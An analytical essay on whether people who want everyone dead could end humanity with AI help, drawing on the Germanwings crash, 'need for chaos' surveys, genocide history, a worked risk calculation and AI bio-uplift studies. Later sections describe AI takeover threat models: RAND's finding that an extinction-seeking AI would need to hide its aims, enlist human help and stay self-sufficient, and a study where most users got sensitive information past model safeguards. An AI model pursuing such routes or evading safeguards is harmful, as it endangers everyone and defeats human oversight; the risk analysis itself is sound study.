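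Lubitz was not known to have a cause or to hold a grudge against his passengers. He was also a trained and trusted professional, so his case bears on Amodei's suggestion that people skilled enough to cause a catastrophe usually have too much to lose. A career restrains someone who expects to keep it. The investigators thought Lubitz probably feared losing his if he reported his condition, so the career that should have held him back may have been part of what was troubling him.

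Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The captain spent his last minutes trying to get back into the cockpit, but the strengthened door stopped him.

Lubitz killed everyone on the plane, but he doesn't seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since a pilot with that aim would have headed for a city. The size of the aircraft largely determined how many people died with him, and there is no sign that a larger number would have attracted or deterred him. That indifference is troubling because, if his means of suicide had endangered a thousand people, or a million, we don't know that he would have looked for another.

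Cases like this are very rare, and airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year. The captain of a Mozambican airliner did much the same in November 2013, killing himself and 32 others, and investigators suspect a few other pilots of doing so. Almost all pilots who become seriously depressed harm no passengers.

### What surveys find about wanting chaos

Attackers are few, and many die before anyone can question them. Political psychologists have instead asked ordinary people whether they would like to see everything destroyed. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines the *need for chaos* as a wish to destroy the established order so that something new can begin. The paper treats this need as a state of mind that comes and goes, not a fixed trait, and develops a seven-item scale to measure it.

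People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7. One item is "I think society should be burned to the ground", and another is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Even the item closest to omnicide describes a fantasy with survivors, in which a natural disaster kills "most of humanity" and a small group begins again.

Petersen and colleagues ran eight surveys in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants. The 1,004 people in the first survey scored an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of them rejected most of the statements.

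Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, wanted to know whether the people who did agree were all alike. They surveyed 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and used a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers. It produced four groups:

| Group | Share of each country's sample | Average on "most of humanity" (1–7) | Average on "destroying beautiful things" (1–7) |
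| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low Chaos | 60–70% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Rebuilders | 8–13% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Medium Chaos | 15–21% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| High Chaos | 3–10% | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Rebuilders want to tear down institutions and replace them, but don't enjoy destruction for its own sake. The High Chaos group agrees with every item, most strongly with those about pointless destruction. Arceneaux and colleagues describe its members as nihilists who are looking out only for themselves. They mostly set the Medium Chaos group aside, partly because its members in Britain and the United States tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. The High Chaos group may have the same problem, since a bored or mischievous person could also answer every item with a six or seven.

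Later surveys show that agreement depends heavily on the wording. In early 2025 the University of Delaware put four of the items to 1,600 Americans, and fewer than 20 per cent agreed with each (Young and Arceneaux, 2025, *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk*). At about the same time, Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* reported that 29 per cent of 1,000 Americans agreed that thinking about political and social institutions makes them want to "just let them all burn", though only 7 per cent agreed strongly. In a Penn State survey, 31 per cent of people who had recently been to a protest or rally agreed with the same statement. Protesters presumably hope to change something, so many of those who agreed were probably expressing disgust with politicians.

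In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) tested a translation on a non-representative sample of 817 German speakers recruited online. The average for the item about most of humanity was 1.60, and the most common answer was the strongest possible disagreement. People with higher overall scores were more likely to think political violence could be justified (a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and to be willing to support or join illegal and violent action for their own group (0.35).

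So the answers seem to mean something, but a willingness reported in a survey is only another survey answer, and none of these studies followed people to see whether they hurt anyone. Petersen and colleagues mainly tested whether high scorers would share nasty rumours about politicians. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers tied the results to what people entertain "when they sit alone (and, perhaps, lonely) in front of the computer".

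A rough calculation suggests that far more people agree with such ideas than act on them. The High Chaos group made up 5 per cent of the American sample, equivalent to about 13 million adults. Even if each of the FBI's 1,474 cases involved a different member of that group, there would be about one case for every 9,000 members. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the thought is common, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many people would act on it.

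### Notoriety, an audience and chosen victims

Defenders of the self-interest argument can reply that even these attackers want something from other people. Some want fame or a network of admirers, and others want revenge on a particular school or on women in general. Extinction would leave nobody to remember them. It would kill their chosen victims, but also billions of people they had never thought about. A slow and anonymous method, such as releasing a disease, would not give them the moment of power that a gunman gets.

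Much of the evidence supports this. Clifford has seen people linked to 764 boast that the government now ranks them alongside the Islamic State. School shooters study and imitate Columbine, which made its attackers famous. Even the Palm Springs bomber, who wanted all life to end, tried to livestream his attack. Petersen and colleagues found that need-for-chaos scores were highest among people who crave status and feel they have lost it. On their theory, such people hope to frighten others into respecting them or to do well in a more violent world, and both hopes require other people to be alive.

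But some killers don't fit this reply. In 1982 somebody killed seven people in the Chicago area by poisoning painkillers sold in ordinary shops. The killer, whom the police have never identified, had little control over who would die. Lubitz didn't choose his victims either, and he left no manifesto. A former girlfriend told the newspaper *Bild* that he had once said everyone would know his name one day. That would fit the reply, but it is one person's recollection after the event.

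A wish for fame also doesn't usefully limit how much damage an attacker would do, short of extinction. A higher death toll brings more coverage, so someone who wants to be remembered has a reason to kill a thousand people instead of ten, and would still have an enormous audience after killing a million. A slow method doesn't have to be anonymous either. Someone who released a disease and claimed responsibility would be the most famous person alive while it spread, and a suicidal attacker might not care what came afterwards.

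The kinds of violence that attackers imitate can also change. Few teenagers planned massacres like Columbine before it happened. If someone became famous through a biological attack, others who now fantasize about shootings might start to consider biological attacks.

The reply is stronger as a claim about what these attackers want than about what they would refuse to do. Hardly any of them seem to want everyone dead, and the one who wrote that he did also wanted a film, which would need an audience. So premise 1 holds for most of them, but only in the sense that their aims require someone to be left to notice. This tells us little about what someone like Lubitz would do with a more destructive weapon, since we know only that the deaths of 149 other people didn't stop him.

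## What genocide and mass killing by governments show

Andreas Lubitz could kill no more people than his aircraft held. A government can kill millions, and several did in the twentieth century. As far as anyone can tell, all of these governments wanted some people to survive, as premise 1 predicts. But many killed far fewer people than they planned because they lost a war or ran short of men, so their motives only partly explain why others survived.

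### Counting the dead

The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 defines *genocide* as certain acts, including killing and preventing births, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A few hundred murders could qualify if the killers meant to destroy a group. The definition leaves out political groups and social classes, so scholars use *politicide* for killing people because of their politics or class.

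The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the broader term *democide* for the murder of any person or people by a government, whatever the reason. In an assessment of his work, the political scientist Barbara Harff explains that it covers genocide, politicide, deliberate famines, and the deaths of prisoners whose guards don't care whether they live. It doesn't cover soldiers who die in battle.

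Rummel (1994), in *Death by Government*, estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1986. The University of Hawaii's *20th Century Democide* gives his later estimate of 262 million for the whole 20th century, six times the number of people who died in combat in all the century's wars. He added 38 million after deciding that the Chinese famine of 1958–62 was intentional, and 50 million for colonial rule. These 88 million deaths, a third of the new total, depend on two judgements, one of them about whether a famine that a government caused counts as murder.

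Harff complained in 1996 that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) compared Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high, because they relied largely on hearsay and heavily biased authors. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, which is unlikely when most available sources exaggerate. Harff has since become more sympathetic to Rummel, because few killers keep honest records and everyone's estimates are shaky. Her own first figures for Cambodia ranged from 1.9 to 3 million deaths, and she lowered them after reading a CIA study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

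Other researchers count more narrowly. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) studies the 43 atrocities since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *UCDP One-sided Violence Dataset* includes groups that killed at least 25 civilians in a year. These datasets are better for studying why killing starts and stops, but they can't replace Rummel's total because they leave out the first half of the twentieth century.

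The table shows some of the worst episodes. The last column is based on assumed world populations of 2.3 billion in the early 1940s, 3 billion in 1960, 4.1 billion in 1975 and 5.6 billion in 1994.

| Episode | Deaths | Share of the targeted group | Share of humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese famine, 1958–62 | 38 million (Rummel) | About 6% of China's people | 1.3% |
| All killings by Nazi Germany, 1933–45 | 20.9 million (Rummel) | Varied greatly between groups | 0.9% |
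| The Holocaust, part of the row above | 5.5–6 million | About two-thirds of Europe's Jews | 0.25% |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.2–3 million (Harff) | 17–43% of all Cambodians | 0.03–0.07% |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000–800,000 | About three-quarters of the country's Tutsi | 0.01% |

The Soviet Union has the highest death toll in Rummel's 1994 book, nearly 62 million, but that total covers seven decades, and historians who use the Soviet archives generally give much lower figures.

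Errors in Rummel's method hardly affect the self-interest argument, though they matter a great deal to historians of Yugoslavia. Even by his figures, the Chinese famine killed little more than one in eighty of the world's people. The shares of targeted groups that were killed are more worrying, because they show how thorough a government can be when it controls the people it wants dead.

### Why governments kill

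Benjamin Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* that the impulse for genocide usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, who use mass killing to protect their power or achieve their most important goals. The rest of society often gives them little active support. In a review also titled *Final Solutions*, Stanton describes this argument as treating mass killing as a rational choice by elites who feel threatened.

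Some of the research that Harff reviews fits this view. Mass killing is more likely just after an abrupt change of power, when new rulers suppress their opponents, and in civil wars where a government faces a major armed challenge. Democratic governments can also commit mass killing. In 1989–90, Sri Lanka's government authorised military squads to hunt down suspected supporters of a rebellion, and the squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people.

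Harff herself puts more weight on ideology. She finds that governments whose ideology excludes some of their people often resort to mass killing, and that the highest death tolls came from attempts to remake a whole society. The historian Christopher Browning adds in *Ordinary Men* (2024) that war divides the world into "our people" and "the enemy", and that racist stereotypes make it easier to stop seeing the enemy as human. Even if a leader's strategy may explain why the killing happens, ideology helps explain who the leader regards as a threat or a waste of food.

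The Nazi Hunger Plan had both ideological and pragmatic supporters. Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, describes a meeting on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Senior officials from the main ministries agreed that the German army would have to live off Soviet food and that many millions of people would starve as a result. Herbert Backe, the agriculture official behind the idea, was a committed racist who put the Soviet Union's "surplus population" at 20 to 30 million. General Georg Thomas, the armed forces' economic expert, was more of a pragmatist and had sometimes toyed with opposing Hitler's war. He backed the plan because it would free railway space for fuel and ammunition.

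Thomas's reasoning is close to that of the imaginary AI that kills people to use their electricity to calculate pi. Having a use for their grain was enough reason for him to let the people in Kiev or Minsk starve, whether or not he hated them. Unlike the AI, he shared with other people a wish to feed somebody.

### Who was supposed to benefit

On the first of two readings, the history of genocide supports premise 1, because the killers always aimed at some groups for the benefit of others. *Generalplan Ost* ("General Plan East"), the SS's plan for eastern Europe, is a good example. According to Yad Vashem's *Generalplan Ost*, the planners meant to kill the region's Jews, expel 31 million other people to western Siberia and bring in 10 million Germans. Tooze thinks the number of victims would have been closer to 45 million once population growth is included. Nobody had decided where they would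 all go, so "expulsion" would have killed enormous numbers of people.

The planners took great care over the settlers who would replace the existing population. Most settler families were to have at least 20 hectares, enough for a comfortable income. The planned population density was 80 people per square kilometre, compared with 133 in Germany in 1939. The budget reached 67 billion Reichsmarks, about two-thirds of Germany's national income in 1941.

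They also wanted some of the conquered population. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung* quotes the June 1942 version, which would have counted an area as Germanised once Germans owned the land and held the professional, official and better working-class jobs. That leaves out unskilled jobs, so the planners presumably expected Slavs to do some of them. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his senior officers that Germany could not afford to build the settlements without slaves.

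Cambodia is a harder case because the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979, killed mostly people of its own ethnic group, including loyal members of the movement. Harff says it saw many of its victims as undesirable, for reasons that kept changing. A regime like that may keep shrinking the group it claims to be killing for. Still, the Khmer Rouge's leaders wanted to rule a purified Cambodia, and they needed people to grow rice.

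How atrocities end also gives this reading some support. Bellamy (2015) found in *When states go bad* that about half of mass killings by states since 1945 ended only when the killers decided to stop, usually because they had achieved their goals. Conley and Hazlett, who also include armed groups and use stricter categories, judged that 16 of the 43 atrocities they studied (37 per cent) ended as the perpetrators had planned. Killers who stop once they achieve their goals must have had limited goals, as premise 1 predicts.

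### What stopped the killers

On the second reading, the killers stopped because they were defeated, killing took too many resources, or they lacked the means to continue, and they would have gone on if they could. The other 27 of Conley and Hazlett's cases are evidence for this reading. In 11 of them, the perpetrators were forced from power. In the other 16, they kept their goals and power but turned to other methods, sometimes because killing had come to take too many resources or wasn't working. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* reports that these 27 atrocities lasted 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.9 years for those that ended as planned.

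The Holocaust is the best-documented example. On 20 January 1942, 15 senior Nazi officials met in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Yad Vashem's *Reich Secret Document*, a translation of the minutes, lists about 11 million people country by country. They include 330,000 in England, 18,000 in Switzerland, 8,000 in Sweden and 4,000 in Ireland, none of which Germany ever conquered. The House of the Wannsee Conference's *Statistics Catastrophe* points out that this list, by the SS official Adolf Eichmann, was inaccurate but still served as a target. The minutes also record that the timing of the main operations would depend largely on military developments.

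By a rough calculation, the Nazis killed about four in ten of the people on the list. Browning estimates in *One Day in Jozefow* (1991) that 75 to 80 per cent of the Holocaust's victims were still alive in mid-March 1942. If 5.5 to 6 million people died in total, then between 4.1 and 4.8 million died after that date. Most of the others on the list fled, lived where German forces never arrived, or were still alive when Germany lost, and there is no sign that the Nazis chose to spare them. Some probably existed only in Eichmann's faulty statistics.

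The Hunger Plan failed for more practical reasons. The planners seem to have thought they could starve a city just by taking the grain. But people in Soviet cities bought food on the black market or went to live with relatives in the countryside. Sealing off Minsk, Kiev or Kharkov would have taken a very large number of soldiers, whom Germany needed at the front. Local officials began handing out some food because they didn't want to provoke the population while the war was going badly.

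The plan worked on people who couldn't leave. By the end of 1941, German forces had captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers, and only 1.1 million of them were still alive. They had shot at least 600,000, and most of the others died of hunger, cold and disease. In Minsk, Jews received no more than 420 calories a day. The same officials had condemned both the prisoners and the people of the cities, and the main difference between the two groups was that the prisoners were fenced in.

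Generalplan Ost ran into similar trouble. In 1942 Himmler ordered a trial of the plan around Zamość, in occupied Poland. The SS sorted the local Poles into those who could work, those to be sent out of the way to villages, and those to be sent to Auschwitz and Majdanek. The Poles fought back, tens of thousands escaped into the forests, and the SS had to bring in thousands of police and troops. It gave up in the summer of 1943. By then the Nazis had lost interest in the wider plan, because their defeat at Stalingrad had made it doubtful that they would keep the land.

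In Rwanda in 1994, an extremist government drawn from the Hutu majority set out to kill the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary neighbours killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. Valentino's claim that mass killing needs little public support fits this case poorly, since the political scientist Scott Straus has estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. The UN withdrew most of its peacekeepers after the killing began. The killing ended when a mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, defeated the government in July. The killers had not killed as many people as they wanted to, and many of the surviving Tutsi were alive because the rebels reached them before the killers did.

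The two readings are compatible. If Germany had won the war and carried out both of its eastern plans in full, 30 million people would have starved and another 45 million would have lost their homes and probably their lives, assuming no one was counted in both totals. That is 75 million people, or about 3 per cent of humanity, and Germans would have survived to use the farmland. The Nazis killed around 20 million people instead of perhaps 80 or 90 million because they lost the war and lacked manpower, but their motives explain why none of their plans came anywhere near two billion deaths.

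### The people who did the killing

Mass killing has always required many people, any of whom might refuse. Browning's study of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shows how often people refuse.

The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged workers from Hamburg, and few of them had seen combat. On 13 July 1942 it arrived in the Polish village of Józefów with orders to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the orders with tears in his eyes. He then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen did.

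More men dropped out during the day. Some asked for other duties after shooting one or two people, and others hung around the trucks trying to look busy. Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. By nightfall the battalion had shot about 1,500 people.

Refusing was safer than many of the men later claimed. Browning writes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which someone suffered dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. One lieutenant in the battalion openly refused to take part, asked to go home to Hamburg, and was promoted there. The men who shot gave reasons such as not wanting to look like cowards in front of the others. Browning knows of no other commander who invited his men to decline as openly as Trapp did, but Trapp's offer did not prevent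 the massacre at Józefów.

Browning compares the battalion with the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's psychology experiments, who thought they were giving another person electric shocks:

| What the volunteer experienced | Share who obeyed to the end |
| --- | --- |
| Did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks | Nearly all |
| Heard the victim | Two-thirds |
| Heard and saw the victim | 40% |
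| Had to force the victim's hand onto the plate | 30% |

The experimenter told the volunteers that the shocks would do no permanent damage, so the comparison is loose. But the battalion behaved in much the same way. In later operations, when other units did more of the shooting or trains took the victims to Treblinka, the policemen who had rounded up the victims felt hardly any responsibility.

Individual conscience was therefore a weak check. The number of people available was a stronger one, but how strong depended on the job. The four SS murder squads that followed the army into the Soviet Union had little more than 3,000 men in total, far fewer than it took to hold a hostile city under siege. With the help of local militias, they killed hundreds of thousands of people in less than a year.

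If obedient machines had replaced the battalion at Józefów, the dozen men who stepped out would have made no difference, as they made none in 1942. Machines would have mattered more in Minsk and Zamość, where the occupiers lacked the troops to do what they wanted. With enough of them, the Hunger Plan might have killed something like the 20 to 30 million people its authors had in mind. (They might also make a ruler almost impossible to overthrow, which a later section discusses.)

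A ruler who wanted to kill everyone would have the most trouble finding willing people. Trapp's men went along partly because their comrades did, and because the victims were outsiders. It is hard to imagine an army obeying an order to kill its own families and then itself. A few small sects have done something similar, but a state would have to persuade hundreds of thousands of people, and refusal can spread. When actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on in Milgram's experiment, 90 per cent of the volunteers refused too. No government has given such an order, so this is a guess about human nature. If it is right, the need for willing people has been a very strong check on extinction, though a poor one on genocide.

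An obedient AI would weaken that check. Until machines can build and repair themselves, people would still have to supply them, and some of those people might refuse. Milgram's result for supporting tasks suggests that many would not, especially if they don't know what the machines are for. AI companies could restore part of the check by training their models to refuse, but a government might be able to insist on a model that doesn't.

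### What the absence of an attempt can prove

No government is known to have tried to kill everyone, even though some rulers had enormous power, felt extreme hatred and cared very little about human life. They hated particular groups, and they wanted other people to live on the land they had emptied. This history is evidence that genocidal dictators do not usually come to want everyone dead.

This record is much weaker evidence that no ruler would ever try to end humanity. If one in 50 of the regimes or armed groups that kill on this scale would try to do so if they could, there would still be a 42 per cent chance of finding none among Conley and Hazlett's 43 cases.

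Hardly any of the 43 could have killed everyone, and someone without the means has little reason to try or even to mention it. Rulers may also change their minds about who deserves to live, as Hitler's orders in the last weeks of the war suggest. Plots that failed early may be missing. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) note in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* that critics have faulted older collections for leaving out attempts at genocide that failed or were prevented.

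The record also comes almost entirely from methods that killers can aim at particular people, such as shooting them or starving them inside a blockade. The SS could be confident that these methods would not harm the farmers it hoped to settle in Ukraine, but it could not have counted on that with a contagious disease.

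## How to estimate the risk from a few people with rare motives

A government that wanted everyone dead would have trouble finding enough people to help, but someone with an obedient AI might need far fewer helpers, or none. Premise 2 is that the people whose aims don't require anyone else to stay alive are too few or too weak to end the world. Nobody knows exactly how many of these people there are or how powerful they are, but a calculation with invented figures can show which unknowns matter most.

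### Multiplying four numbers

The calculation needs four inputs:

- *access*: how many people can use an AI capable enough to help
- *motive*: what share of them want everyone dead
- *attempt rate*: the chance that such a person makes an attempt in any given year
- *success chance*: the chance that an attempt kills everyone

Suppose 1.2 billion people have access and one in ten million of them has the motive, which makes 120 people. If each has a 2 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year, there will be about 2.4 attempts a year, or 72 over 30 years. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of extinction within 30 years is about 0.7 per cent.

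If one attempt in 100 succeeds and everything else stays the same, each of the 120 people has a 0.02 per cent chance of ending the world in any year. The chance that none of them does over 30 years is 0.9998 to the power of 3,600 (120 people times 30 years), or about 49 per cent. The chance of extinction is therefore about 51 per cent. Adding up the yearly chances would give 72 per cent, which is too high because the world can end only once.

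None of these inputs is an estimate, but the two results differ by a factor of about 70 even though the number of people with the motive is the same in both. So we can't tell whether such people are dangerous just from knowing that they are rare.

### How rare the motive would have to be

Someone who would accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction over 30 years can run the same calculation backwards to find how many people with the motive the world could contain without exceeding that risk. The table keeps the attempt rate at 2 per cent a year.

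| Success chance | Chance of extinction in 30 years with 120 such people | Most such people possible without exceeding 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.007% | About 16,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 0 |

If killing everyone is nearly impossible, the risk can be acceptable even with thousands of people who would like to do it. If one attempt in 100 would succeed, the risk is acceptable only if there is no more than one such person among 1.2 billion users, and nobody could be confident that there wasn't a second. Premise 2 therefore depends much more on these people being weak than on there being few of them.

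Nobody has a good estimate of how common the motive is. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people have it. If a handful means eight, the share is one in a billion, a hundredth of the figure in the example, and the 51 per cent falls to 0.7 per cent. Surveys can't provide a good estimate, because far more people agree with destructive statements than act on them. Counting known plotters could miss people who want everyone dead but never say so.

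The attempt rate is almost as uncertain. At 2.4 attempts a year, there would have been about 130 since police stopped the RISE plot in 1972. The known plots to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, are a tiny fraction of that number. This suggests 2 per cent is too high for people without AI. It is weaker evidence about people with AI, who might have a realistic chance of success.

### What the calculation assumes

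The calculation treats attempts as independent, but real attempts would affect one another. Bostrom points out that if one person destroyed a city with a home-made nuclear bomb, people everywhere would know it was possible, and more of them might choose to do it. A failed attack could make later ones less likely if governments responded by restricting the technology.

Attempts may also succeed or fail for a shared reason. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI makes it feasible to kill everyone. If it does, one attempt in ten succeeds. Otherwise, every attempt fails. The average success chance is still 1 in 100, but the risk over 30 years is about 10 per cent instead of 51. Most of the uncertainty is about whether AI makes killing everyone feasible, and repeated attempts don't change that.

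It is just as easy to underestimate the risk by using only a best guess. Someone might think a success chance of 1 in 10,000 is most likely but see a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. They should put the risk at nearly 6 per cent, not the 0.7 per cent implied by their best guess alone. Almost nine-tenths of that risk comes from the chance that the true figure is 1 in 100.

The inputs would also change over 30 years. AI will probably become more capable, and defences may improve. If companies stop their models from helping with such attacks, fewer people will have access to that help, even though 1.2 billion people keep using the models for other things.

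### Whether ability and motive go together

Before AI could help, people could attempt a catastrophic biological attack only if they had the skill themselves. Suppose 80,000 people in the world did. If each had a one in ten million chance of wanting everyone dead, the expected number with both the skill and the motive would be 0.008, so there would probably be no such person.

The true number may be even lower if, as Amodei suggests, people with that much skill are unusually unlikely to want to commit mass murder. He fears AI will break this correlation. In the example, giving 1.2 billion people the skill raises the expected number from 0.008 to 120, even if no one becomes more hateful.

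Skilled people sometimes kill. Amodei's examples include Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who "seems to have" carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If he was responsible, a long career in science didn't stop him, and his job gave him the expertise and the material.

But Ivins is a poor example of someone who wanted everyone dead. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, and some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin. Investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on, which would have worked only if there were people left to vaccinate. Amodei thinks lack of ability explains why none of the well-known skilled attackers used a contagious disease, but Ivins's motive may be a better explanation in his case.

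Amodei thinks the best objection is that many disturbed people would lack the patience or interest for a biological attack. This would lower the attempt rate in the calculation. If only one in 20 of the 120 people had the patience and interest, the 51 per cent would fall to about 3.5 per cent.

Amodei accepts part of the objection and would bet against biological attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. But he points out that terrorists with a cause can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and he expects the risk to add up across millions of people and several years. The need for patience also protects less as AI does more of the work, because telling an AI to do a job takes much less persistence than following its instructions for months.

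Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is a broader group than the 120. It consists of people who would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them. He counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or halving global economic output for more than a decade. Someone could want that without wanting extinction, since killing 15 per cent would leave about 6.8 billion people alive.

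Bostrom uses imaginary weapons to show that the danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If anyone could easily build a bomb that destroys a city, hundreds of people would probably each destroy one. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year producing a disease that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Fewer willing people are needed to cause a catastrophe when each success does more damage. By the same reasoning, he says, a handful of leaders being able to start a nuclear war would not be very alarming if only one in a million people in their position would choose to.

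Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, proposes deradicalising people to shrink the residual. How much this could help depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Halving the number of people with the motive would halve the 0.7 per cent risk but only reduce the 51 per cent risk to about 30 per cent.

### Three routes to extinction, and why groups are rare

Kallenborn and Ackerman write that terrorists might end humanity by attacking it, by sabotaging something that protects it, or by causing harm that indirectly leads to extinction.

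Terrorists could use their own weapon or provoke states into using theirs, for example by faking evidence that one nuclear power had attacked another. Kallenborn and Ackerman think disease is the only existing kind of weapon that terrorists could plausibly make themselves and that might threaten everyone. Even then, the terrorists would need extraordinary capability. Provoking a war takes less technology, but it depends on leaders reacting exactly as the terrorists hope.

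Sabotage can be much easier than a direct attack. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, someone could kill everyone by delaying the mission to deflect it, without attacking people directly. In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, a university interview by Stone (2023), Ackerman called this the "much more plausible" route. But sabotage of this kind works only if another disaster is already on its way, so in most years its chance of success is zero. An asteroid that astronomers found in 2022 is large enough to cause such a disaster, according to the study, but they don't expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries.

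Ordinary terrorists could indirectly cause extinction without wanting it. They might kill thousands of people with a disease, and governments might respond by restricting biological research so severely that nobody can develop a treatment for a later, worse pandemic. Or a government might remove the safeguards from a powerful AI so that it can hunt the terrorists down, and then lose control of it. The calculation leaves out cases like these because it counts only people who want everyone dead. They violate premise 4, that the harm done stays close to the harm intended.

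Working in a group makes a direct attack much easier, but a group needs a shared motive. People join violent organisations for many reasons, such as family loyalty, romance or a love of danger, and Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that many who join for such reasons would help kill everyone. The 120 people in the example would also have to find one another among 1.2 billion without attracting police attention, unless an obedient AI did the work of a group for them.

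In August 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that the risk was extremely low in the near to medium term. They named AI as something that could lower the barriers considerably. In the interview, Ackerman said the threat was "not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment". That was a reasonable judgement about the terrorists of 2023, but in both the study and the interview, it depended on the technology available.

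### How hard it is to kill everyone

The chance of success matters most, and RAND's 2025 study is a reason to think it is low. Its researchers asked whether an AI trying to exterminate humanity could succeed through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, reported in Scientific American that even firing all the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 of them, would probably leave survivors. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

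A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the researchers thought that even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. They concluded that a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone who caught them. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the attacker would have to reach them too.

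The study found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems that do the damage, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on after society had collapsed. A person directing an obedient AI supplies the aim, but somebody who dies in the first wave of a plague can't hunt for survivors on remote islands. The AI would have to keep carrying out its orders after everyone who could repair its machines was dead. A murderous user would therefore need a nearly self-sufficient AI, just as a misaligned AI would need to be nearly self-sufficient to do without people.

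Critics have replied that the study considered only three methods and that a superhuman AI might find others. They add that an attacker doesn't have to kill everyone at once. Armies usually conquer a country by killing a small part of its population, and the rest surrender. A conqueror of the whole world could then take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. This reply is strong if the attacker is a misaligned superintelligence or a dictator who commands one, but much weaker if the attacker is a lone person who has released a disease and controls nothing else.

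New technology could also remove the protection that isolation offers. Amodei cites a 2024 warning from prominent scientists about "mirror life", artificial organisms that other living things might be unable to digest. In the worst case, they could spread and crowd out all life on Earth. According to a report published with the warning, people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Scientists are very unsure what such organisms would do, but an island or a bunker might be no defence against them.

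RAND's findings are much less reassuring about disasters short of extinction. A plague that killed seven billion people would count as a failed attempt in the calculation, because a billion would survive. Even if each of the 72 attempts had only a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, some of them might kill millions.

### How much AI help has raised the chances

Researchers have measured whether AI makes people better at tasks related to biological weapons. These measurements help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many people have the motive.

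The results are strongest for tasks done on computers. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate, and that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The research organisation METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

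Laboratory work has been harder to improve with AI. In the Active Site trial, 5.2 per cent of the novices with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pools the results of all the tasks and estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that AI provides real uplift only when it raises people's practical skills enough for them to do the work competently.

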